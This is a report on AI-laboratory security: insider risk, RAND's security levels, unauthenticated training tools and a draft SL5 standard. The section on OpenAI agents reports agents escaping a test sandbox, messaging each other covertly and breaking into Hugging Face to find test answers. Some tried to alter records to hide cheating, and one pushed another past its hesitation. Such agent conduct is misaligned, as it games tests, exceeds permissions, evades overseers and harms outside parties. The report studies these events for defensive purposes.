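An attacker may not have to break into the network if a developer installs malicious software there. Two groups of researchers demonstrated versions of this in July 2026. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty et al., 2026) showed that a compromised component of training software could leak a model's training settings and plant hidden behaviour in the model. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi et al., 2026), compromised training tools leaked private training data through the finished model, and 93.3% of the study's participants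 failed to spot the malicious code.

Both groups were running experiments, and neither stole any weights. Still, requiring a password on the cluster would not have stopped either method, because a legitimate user installs the software and starts the job.

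## What does it change for people and AI agents already inside the network?

Software that trusts everyone on the network protects only against outsiders. An insider, meaning a person or AI agent with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, is already past the network's outer checks. How much the lack of further checks helps them depends on what they already had permission to do.

### What an insider gains

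The missing checks matter least for the people who work on the frontier model. They can already read its weights under their own names, so a password on Ray would not slow them down. The checks matter more for everyone else on the network, such as an engineer on another project or a contractor in the finance department. On a flat network, these people can reach the weights just by submitting a job to an open tool. If the tools checked identity and permissions, they would have to steal a colleague's password or find a flaw, and they might lose their nerve or get caught.

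The table uses the hypothetical laboratory with 3,000 devices again. It assumes that each device belongs to a different person, that 300 of these people use the cluster, and that only 30 need the frontier model's weights. Nobody knows how likely an employee is to attempt a theft in a given year, so the table uses two invented rates. It also assumes that people decide independently.

| Who can read the weights | People | Chance that someone tries in a year, at 1 in 10,000 per person | Chance at 1 in 1,000 per person |
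| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone on the network (no authentication) | 3,000 | 26% | 95% |
| Anyone with a cluster account (authentication only) | 300 | 3% | 26% |
| People who need the weights (authentication and authorization) | 30 | 0.3% | 3% |

Authentication reduces the group from 3,000 to 300 by keeping out people without an account. Reducing it to 30 requires authorization, because the other 270 are genuine users with valid passwords. The percentages refer to attempted thefts, not successful ones.

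### How many people should have access?

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that laboratories should make a significant effort to reduce it. They agreed much less about how feasible particular methods are, such as bribing an employee, extorting one, or getting a spy hired. The public evidence behind the consensus comes mostly from outside AI. Most of the cases RAND cites involve government spies, such as Ana Montes, who worked for Cuba inside US intelligence, but they also include a woman who stole trade secrets from Motorola before boarding a plane to China.

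Protection against insiders starts at SL3, the third of RAND's security levels, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND also expects measures against insiders to work against some outsiders, since an intruder who takes over an employee's account or laptop looks much like that employee.

The experts' disagreement over whether to cut access to the low tens of people may depend partly on how likely any one employee is to steal. At the lower rate in the table, cutting access from 300 people to 30 reduces the yearly chance of an attempt by less than three percentage points, which may not seem worth the disruption to 270 researchers. At the higher rate, which might be realistic if a foreign intelligence service were recruiting or threatening staff, the same cut lowers the chance from 26% to 3%. With a short list, a recruiter knows exactly whom to approach, but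 a security team can also watch 30 people more easily than 300. RAND thinks permitted interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

### Who sent the request?

Missing authentication also makes it harder to find out afterwards who did something (attribution). A tool can log the time, content and network address of a request that arrives without an identity, but not the sender's name. Even at its lowest security level, RAND wants laboratories to record which account accessed the weights and when, but a tool without accounts can't identify the account. From the second level, RAND also wants these records kept where nobody can edit them.

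A laboratory can often fill part of the gap from other records.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logins | Who signed in to which machine, and when | What that person then sent to an open tool |
| Scheduler | Who submitted each job, and which nodes ran it | Requests sent directly to a running Ray cluster or PyTorch process |
| Storage | Which account read which file | The person responsible, if all of a tool's jobs use one account |
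| Network traffic | Which machine connected to which | Which of that machine's users was responsible |

Suppose somebody sends a job to an open Ray cluster, and the job copies a checkpoint. The storage records show only the account that Ray uses for every job. The network records trace the request to a shared machine, and the login records show that 12 researchers were using it at the time. All 12 are now suspects, although probably only one of them sent the job.

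If each researcher had connected from their own laptop, the records would show which laptop was used. This is one advantage of RAND's rule against sharing devices and accounts. But an intruder controlling that laptop would create the same records, so the laboratory could still accuse the wrong person.

Poor attribution may also encourage theft. RAND recommends making employees aware that the laboratory monitors how they use the weights, presumably in part as a deterrent. The deterrent will be weaker for someone who knows the records are unlikely to identify them.

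### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a copy appeared on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

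In both cases, the weights leaked after the developers had deliberately given complete copies to people outside the company. Neither leak depended on an unauthenticated tool, so a password on the training cluster would have made no difference, nor would stricter rules for the developers' own staff. The leaks are therefore evidence about the danger of handing out full copies, but they provide little evidence about insiders on a cluster.

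### The Google trade-secrets case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding later copied thousands of confidential documents into a note-taking app and transferred them to a personal computer while pursuing an AI start-up in China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the trial concerned 105 documents in seven categories, all about how Google designs, builds and connects specialised AI chips. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

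The case did not involve model weights. Ding used an employee's ordinary access rather than an unauthenticated tool, so any weakness was in authorization. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. They had a reason to stress this, because they were arguing that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Still, it shows that a company can check everyone's identity and leave sensitive material open to most of its staff.

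The case also shows why attribution matters. The prosecution told the jury that Ding's copying lined up with the start-up's timeline, and that he copied more documents when investors asked for technical details. Investigators can build a timeline like this only from records that connect each copy to a person.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described "a calculated breach of trust". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He upheld the trade-secret convictions,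 though he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government had since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding.

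If a disorganised thief could copy confidential documents for many months, a careful one could presumably do at least as well. But a limit on outgoing data that would stop someone copying model weights might still let a few thousand pages through.

### The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests

AI agents can be insiders too. To train or test them, a laboratory has to let them run code, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated virtual computer. If the sandbox fails, an agent is already inside the laboratory's network.

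In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing hub. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet.

In May, agents in training started using Artifactory to leave each other messages. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, because the company had given them a shared credential for the service. Later that month, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and in June some gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, after the agents' activity had caused it to fail, and restarted the tests, but by 8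 July agents had found another way to reach the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with some private data. They went from running code on one server to having administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

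Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Neither company has reported that the agents stole model weights.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. The following day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a security alert the day before. Its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation.

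The two companies solved the case by comparing traces the agents had left at both ends. Identity records inside OpenAI were weaker because many workloads had used the same Artifactory credential, so it could not show which workload had made a request. OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that no laboratory has about its staff. Some agents had tried to erase or alter records so that automated graders would not notice their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on, which is a good argument for RAND's rule about records that nobody can edit.

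### Would authentication have stopped the agents?

Authentication alone would probably not have stopped the agents, because they used several previously unknown flaws and passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services that had their own connections.

Missing checks helped the agents at several points. After the rebuild, Artifactory still accepted some requests without a login, and agents used these to resume exchanging messages. On their way to Hugging Face, they took over an unprotected service run by a Modal customer. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. That day, agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research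 cluster.

Messages between the agents had the same weakness as software built for a trusted network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

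The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software it uses for customers, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by as much as a hundredfold. However, laboratories do run experimental models with reduced safeguards on their research systems, which may be close to their most valuable weights.

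The response also showed how hard it can be to keep track of weights. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the family of models responsible and locked down their weights. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. If a company urgently looking for its own checkpoints can miss one for six days, laboratories probably have copies they have forgotten about.

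### Would screening and monitoring do more?

One objection is that tool design is a minor issue because the people best placed to steal weights already have permission to use them. On this view, a laboratory should put its effort into hiring carefully, monitoring what people do, and building enough trust that employees report problems. Ding's case gives this some support, since a password on every Google tool would not have stopped an employee from copying documents he was allowed to read.

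OpenAI's account supports the case for monitoring. The company has a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after investigators had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind.

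Several people noticed warning signs at the time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking test and to the agents' use of Artifactory, but staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Monitoring helps only if the people who see an alert understand it and are prepared to interrupt the work.

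Monitoring employees for unusual behaviour also requires a way to tell which requests each employee made, and an open tool hides this. Screening does not cover AI agents or intruders who use an honest employee's account. The lack of passwords is also unlikely to improve trust between colleagues if a theft puts 11 innocent researchers under suspicion.

The best protection against insiders depends on whether they need the weights. For the 30 people in the hypothetical laboratory who do, screening, monitoring and limits on copying are probably more effective than authentication. For the other 2,970, checks in the tools and on the stored weights are more effective, and much easier than watching that many people closely enough to catch one thief.

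### The productivity case for open access

Researchers have good reasons to want broad access. They often can't predict which data or model they will need, and a colleague from another team may spot a mistake the original team missed. If a laboratory let only 30 people use the full weights, it might shut out some of the researchers who study how models work internally, and these researchers may be among the most likely to find that the model is dangerous.

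RAND found that the most controversial measures at its two highest security levels were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration or culture. Estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely.

OpenAI's response to the July incident gives some idea of how much strict controls can slow research. In its first statement, OpenAI said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". By late August, it had paused some training to strengthen its security and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. OpenAI described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that came from investigating a break-in and rebuilding systems in a hurry, so it is a poor guide to the cost and delay the same controls would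 have caused if OpenAI had built them in from the start. It also suggests that open access can lead to expense and delay when it goes wrong.

The productivity argument mainly supports authorizing users to access more. A laboratory could let all 300 cluster users read almost everything and still require each request to identify its sender. Researchers would lose little time if the scheduler handled the passwords automatically, and the laboratory would know whom to ask if a checkpoint went missing.

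## What do the proposed security levels require, and do the laboratories meet them?

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, set out how well a laboratory should protect its weights against increasingly capable attackers. Every level includes at least one measure that a training framework without authentication cannot meet by itself, though none forbids using such a framework. A laboratory can often meet these measures by adding protections around the framework. This gets much harder at SL4, where RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review. According to press accounts from December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3.

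### Which attackers should each level stop?

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and describes those attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or with no particular target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
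| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The SL3 group has the most varied attackers. An insider has far less money and skill than ten professional hackers but starts with access that they lack. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures differ.

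The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level covers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. An attack belongs to SL5 largely because a government has made it a priority. The leading cyber powers can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but SL5-type operations are only the few they care about most.

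RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it thought a system would need at minimum. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND chose where a measure starts based mainly on how likely the attack it prevents would be to succeed against an ordinary technology company. The measure starts at the first level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding. For example, the experts gave attackers at SL1 and SL2 no more than a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery, but gave those at SL3 a 60% to 80% chance, so serious defences against bribed employees begin at SL3.

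RAND offers the benchmarks as a starting point for laboratories to adapt, not as a compliance standard, so a protection outside a tool can count if it achieves the same result. The benchmarks concern only the theft of weights and do not cover an intruder who uses an open tool to sabotage a training run without copying anything.

### How do the levels apply to these tools?

The table below applies RAND's measures to the design of Ray, PyTorch's distributed package and vLLM's traffic between nodes. RAND did not assess individual frameworks level by level.

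| Level | Measure | Does an unauthenticated framework conflict with it? | What could satisfy it from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Record which account read the weights | Yes, if all the tool's jobs share one account | Separate storage accounts for each user |
| SL2 | Encrypt network traffic by default | Yes, on a literal reading | Encryption by the network equipment |
| SL2 | Check a hardware key before anyone uses code that can read the weights | Yes | A login page that is the only way in |
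| SL2 | Make safe settings the default | Yes, as installed | The laboratory's own settings and firewall rules |
| SL3 | Keep outside code near the weights to a minimum | Partly, since training needs some framework | Keeping Ray and similar tools away from the weights |
| SL3 | Stop insiders | Yes, on a flat network | A permitted interface or an isolated room |
| SL4 | Limit outgoing data in hardware | No, the limit works whatever the tool does | Nothing further needed |
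| SL4 | Run only reviewed and approved software | Yes | An exception for business need, or a rebuilt framework |
| SL5 | Isolate the network completely | No, the tools were designed for isolation | Nothing further needed |
| SL5 | Use only in-house software or extremely reliable suppliers | Yes, for most open-source tools | An in-house replacement, or a trusted outside recommendation |

Encryption is the least clear case. At SL1, RAND wants weights encrypted when they cross an untrusted network such as the internet, so unencrypted traffic inside a cluster is acceptable. At SL2, RAND rules out sending unencrypted weights over "public or unencrypted channels". Taken literally, this excludes ordinary PyTorch training of any model too large for one GPU, because the GPUs constantly send each other unencrypted pieces of the weights.

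RAND probably didn't mean to require encryption of the traffic between GPUs. Its examples of encrypted communications are office and server protocols such as HTTPS and encrypted Wi-Fi, and it leaves the protection of weights in use until SL4. Many of its experts also thought that plenty of organisations already had many of the lower-level measures, and those organisations probably weren't encrypting traffic between their GPUs, given how much this slows training.

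The conflict over authentication is clearer. At SL2, anyone who uses the weights, or code that can read them, must first prove their identity with a hardware key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. They must do so again if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed. This requirement covers a researcher who sends Ray a job that reads the weights, but Ray does not check identity by default. A login page in front of Ray would solve the problem if there were no other way to reach it. The rule seems to apply only to people, since the 16 processes of a training job cannot press a button on a key.

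SL2 also includes "security by default", a principle that CISA and its partners urge software suppliers to follow. Under RAND's benchmark, the laboratory has to apply it. The laboratory can meet the measure even if Ray's developers leave token authentication off by default, provided its own installation turns it on and blocks outside connections unless someone deliberately allows them.

At SL3, RAND adds that computers should enforce security rules wherever feasible, so that security does not depend on people following instructions, such as a manual that tells operators to isolate their clusters. A laboratory could comply by automatically applying the same firewall rules to every new cluster.

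The SL3 rule on outside code is harder to satisfy completely. Any program that reads the weights should be simple and use as little external code as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. PyTorch is well established, but it is neither small nor simple, and RAND doubts that it is secure. "As little as possible" still allows a framework that training needs. Ray is easier to keep away from the weights, because a scheduler can start PyTorch jobs without it.

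SL3 also requires a laboratory to check that any supplier whose code could reach the weights is about as secure as the laboratory. This check works for a company that sells software under contract, but it is awkward for a free library with contributors around the world, where the laboratory would have to review the code itself or find someone else who had.

At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. An open Ray cluster whose jobs can read the weights defeats these limits, because anyone who can reach the cluster can read the weights too.

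### Why would popular platforms fail at SL4?

At SL4, only approved programs may run on devices with access to the weights, and each program needs a thorough security review first. RAND writes that popular machine-learning platforms "likely would not pass a strict review because of their many dependencies". A dependency is other software that a program needs to work, and it may have dependencies of its own. The laboratory would have to either put very significant effort into securing an existing platform or build its own.

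Adding authentication to PyTorch would therefore not be enough to meet SL4. A framework could authenticate every connection correctly and still fail the review because of a flaw in a library it uses to read files.

RAND allows an exception for "an important business need". A company that trains models can always argue that it needs a training framework. If it used the exception for PyTorch, the rule would still keep much of the less important software off the cluster, but it would allow the program that constantly handles the weights.

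At SL4, every connection between the protected system and the outside world has to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests, such as a request for the model's answer to a question. Developers normally use Ray by sending it any program they like from their own computers, which this requirement rules out. They would have to work inside the protected system or use something other than Ray.

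The laboratory's choice of boundary determines how much else changes. RAND allows the protected system to be a single device or an entire data centre. The limits on outgoing data apply to each machine in the first case, but only at the edge of the data centre in the second, so thousands of machines inside can exchange data freely. The larger boundary is much more convenient for training, but it recreates the kind of network on which these tools treat every connection as trusted.

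For the internal network, RAND sets a minimum stage at each level from SL1 to SL4, using CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which measures how far an organisation has moved away from trusting its own network. The stages are "Traditional" (SL1), "Initial" (SL2), "Advanced" (SL3) and "Optimal" (SL4). A framework that accepts instructions from any machine solely because it is on the network fits the "Traditional" stage, but it becomes harder to justify at each later stage and clearly does not fit "Optimal".

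### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1, sets out a first plan for achieving it.

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a group founded in March 2025. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group describes itself as a project within the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National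 Security Agency, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its main concern is a laboratory close to automating AI research, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers would be extremely valuable to a rival state even if no customer ever used it. The task force expects that, on the current path, laboratories will build such a model before SL5 security exists.

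The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, mostly those involving buildings, chips and vetted staff. Adding radio shielding to a finished data centre, for example, takes longer than changing a password policy, which a laboratory can do in a week. Chips are probably the hardest to change late, because their designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for some protections that Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to control.

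The draft is a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues say that most requirements from existing high-security standards will still apply. A later version will build on a US Defense Department baseline.

Under the plan, all development, training and internal use of the protected models would take place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network can cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

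This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, and only systems inside them can read the weights directly. Code can run in an enclave only after the laboratory has tested it and signed it cryptographically, which lets a machine confirm that nobody has changed it since. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers require encrypted physical media.

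The rules are looser elsewhere on the network. AI models can write and run experiments without full human review, as long as each experiment stays in a confined environment with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues accept this so that laboratories can keep doing research quickly.

Training across several sites is one unsolved problem. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly. Companies that train one model in several data centres might have to carry updates between them on physical media, perhaps once a day, or give up training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the questions on which they most want advice.

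### Does the draft cover framework software?

Several of the draft's requirements would change how a machine-learning framework could operate inside an enclave. However, the draft does not name PyTorch, Ray or any other framework, and has no rule about whether a framework's processes must authenticate one another.

The most relevant requirement concerns AI accelerators, such as GPUs. Before exchanging data, accelerators in an enclave have to authenticate each other using secrets built into the hardware, without relying on their host computers to authenticate them. In the earlier 16-GPU job, the chip at the address listed for rank 5 would have to prove that it was genuine and running approved firmware, but not that it belonged to that job or which researcher had started the job.

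Accelerators would also encrypt the traffic between them in hardware to protect against interception inside the cluster. Purpose-built chips might reduce the resulting slowdown, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable ones will be available in time.

Accelerators would also have to reject any code without a valid signature. This rules out Ray's ordinary job submission inside an enclave, because it is designed to run whatever a developer sends. It also causes problems for PyTorch's remote procedure calls and for pickle files, both of which can deliver unreviewed instructions.

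Signing each piece of code separately is not quite enough, because an intruder who controls the host computer could combine approved operations in a harmful order. For example, an operation that copies numbers and another that sends results might each be harmless alone but leak the weights when combined. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check that operations follow an approved sequence, or that developers could merge them into larger blocks that reviewers have verified as safe. Either would require deep changes to a framework like PyTorch, which normally sends a GPU a stream of small operations in whatever order the researcher's program calls them.

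The draft's device authentication rule covers only accelerators. It leaves out TCPStore, the address list that PyTorch's processes use to find each other, which runs on an ordinary processor. The signing rules would control which programs run on that processor, but an intruder inside the enclave's network might still be able to change the list. If the chips worked as planned, the intruder could stop the job but could not make an accelerator send weights to an impostor. Without such chips, the missing check would matter as much as it does now.

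Leaving frameworks out of a first draft about long lead times is defensible, because software is usually quicker to change than a building. But RAND expected that securing or replacing the main platforms would take a very significant effort even for SL4. If that is right, a laboratory that waits for its new data centre before starting on the software could have the building ready before any software is approved to run in it.

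### Does an air gap excuse unauthenticated tools?

PyTorch's and Ray's developers tell users to run their software on an isolated network. The most secure design proposed for AI laboratories, at SL5, uses an air gap, which isolates a network about as fully as possible. This design is therefore very close to the conditions these tools were built for, and one could conclude that missing authentication is no longer a problem at SL5.

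RAND's benchmark for SL3 gives this view some support. One of the three ways it allows engineers to use the weights is on an isolated computer or network where they can run any code. This is kept in a room with no outside connections, and guards make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out. A password on Ray would add little protection against theft there, because everyone in the room (at most 50 people) is already allowed to read the weights, and none of them can leave with a copy.

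The argument depends on everyone inside the network having the same permissions, but people on the draft standard's air-gapped network would not. That network would cover most of a laboratory's research and include offices in other cities. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels with different access. AI agents would also run code on the network that no human had fully reviewed.

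Suppose the hypothetical laboratory from earlier moves its 300 cluster users onto such a network, puts the frontier model's weights in an enclave, and runs Ray outside the enclave with tokens switched off. The 270 people who don't need the weights can't reach them through Ray, because the enclave's boundary blocks access. But any of the 300 users, or any agent whose confined environment can connect to Ray, can submit a job that reads every team's code, data and results. The laboratory may not be able to tell afterwards who did it.

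SL5 is supposed to protect model weights and, according to Thiergart and colleagues, research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect the research and software because they are compact.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for protecting this kind of knowledge, in addition to the levels for weights. A laboratory can aim for a different level in each, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods. The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. It becomes stricter at each level from the second upwards.

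A shared Ray cluster without authentication undermines this principle, because it puts everyone's work in one compartment. Ray's developers recommend a separate cluster for each group that needs isolation, which would restore the divisions if each cluster also had its own network segment. A laboratory with dozens of small compartments might find it simpler to use a tool that distinguishes between users.

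An air gap can also fail. RAND lists getting into air-gapped networks as an attack method and cites a review of 15 years of attempts by states. An isolated network still needs new software and training data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want automated screening of everything that enters, with human review of suspicious material, but they admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. A document with hidden instructions might get through and influence an AI agent inside. If the agent then found a cluster that accepted jobs from anyone, it could submit its own without gaining further access.

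RAND's SL5 includes all the measures from SL4, so even a completely isolated network should meet the "Optimal" stage of zero trust. It should also have eight independent layers of defence, and a tool that is safe only because of the air gap can't count as one of them.

So an air gap justifies using an unauthenticated tool in a guarded room where everyone is allowed to see everything. But a working laboratory at SL5 would need a network shared by hundreds of people and AI agents with different permissions, where an air gap is a poor substitute for authentication.

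### How much do experts agree about the higher levels?

The people RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no measures would stop a leading state.

This is hard to settle with evidence. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders mostly learn about the operations that somebody caught, which are probably not the best ones. Still, it seems least plausible that SL3 is enough to stop every attacker. RAND points out that intruders have severely breached several US intelligence agencies, which presumably had stronger protection than a typical technology company.

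The experts also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. This disagreement matters for SL5 because Thiergart and colleagues treat the hardware limit as the protection that still works when all the others have failed.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that staff need to take out. RAND suggested letting no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated SL5 network. At that rate, K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes would take just over 15 months to remove, but a version compressed to four bits per weight would take less than four months. Four months is too short for a model of this size, although RAND also wants several people to approve anything that leaves. Thiergart and colleagues instead tell laboratories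 to set the limit according to the model's size. They acknowledge that a laboratory with a small model would need a different kind of protection.

There was more agreement about which measures belonged at each level than about which contributed most to security, so it is hard to say how much security a laboratory loses by skipping one, such as the approval of training frameworks at SL4.

The experts did agree overwhelmingly on the value of modern, well-run basic security and of confidential computing. Without basic security, a security team can't see or control what is happening. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. In 2024, RAND called it feasible in the near term but not ready for use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found that commercial chips fall short of what SL5 needs, partly because their makers don't try to protect against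 physical attacks.

### What have the laboratories promised?

Some laboratories publish policies that tie their security to how dangerous their models are. RAND cites two early examples from 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under such a policy, a company is meant to assess what a new model can do and then apply protections to match. These policies often define the protections by the type of attacker they should stop, much as RAND's levels do.

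RAND reviewed such policies in 2024 and found that they did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It wrote its benchmarks partly to fill that gap.

A promise to stop a certain type of attacker has an advantage over a list of measures, because a company can't fulfill it while leaving an obvious weakness. But it gives outsiders little information about how the company secures its tools. One company could promise to keep out criminal groups and decide that a firewall around Ray is enough, while another could make the same promise and require everyone who submits a job to identify themselves.

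The draft SL5 standard also lets each laboratory decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and allows the laboratory's own security chief to certify that a building meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Security chiefs contributed to the draft, but their contributions do not commit their companies to reaching SL5.

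### Where do OpenAI and Anthropic stand?

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced systems highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers, including Chinese ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the reviews warned of potentially catastrophic misuse and placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels.

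*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Accounts of the report differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below SL3, which leaves out the possibility that they have reached it. These articles all retell the same Financial Times story, so they don't confirm one another.

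The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because protection against insiders begins at SL3. A laboratory at SL3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates and most employees who try to steal the weights, while one just below it might fail to stop either. Both should expect a leading intelligence agency to succeed if it makes a serious attempt, since stopping those attempts is the purpose of SL4.

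Each rating covers a laboratory's security as a whole, from door locks to staff vetting, so neither shows whether a company's Ray clusters require a password or who can reach its PyTorch jobs. A company could reach SL3 with an open Ray cluster if its weights were secured behind a permitted interface. It could also authenticate every tool it uses and still miss SL3 because of poor physical security at its data centre.

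No official body awards these levels, and RAND calls judging real systems against them challenging and even controversial. Two competent reviewers could reach different answers, especially if they had different access to the system. At SL3, RAND wants outside testers to receive the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. Reviewers with less access would have to guess about internal tools, because a cluster's settings can't be seen from outside. EconoTimes does not say who carried out the reviews or how much access they had. The rating, which was leaked to a newspaper, is best understood as an informed judgement.

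OpenAI's account of its July 2026 incident is partial evidence of whether it met SL2. At that level, a laboratory should either prevent stray copies of its weights or search for them regularly. OpenAI missed a checkpoint for six days, which suggests that its searches were not working very well. The company has since tightened its security, so the incident is better evidence of its security in July than in December.

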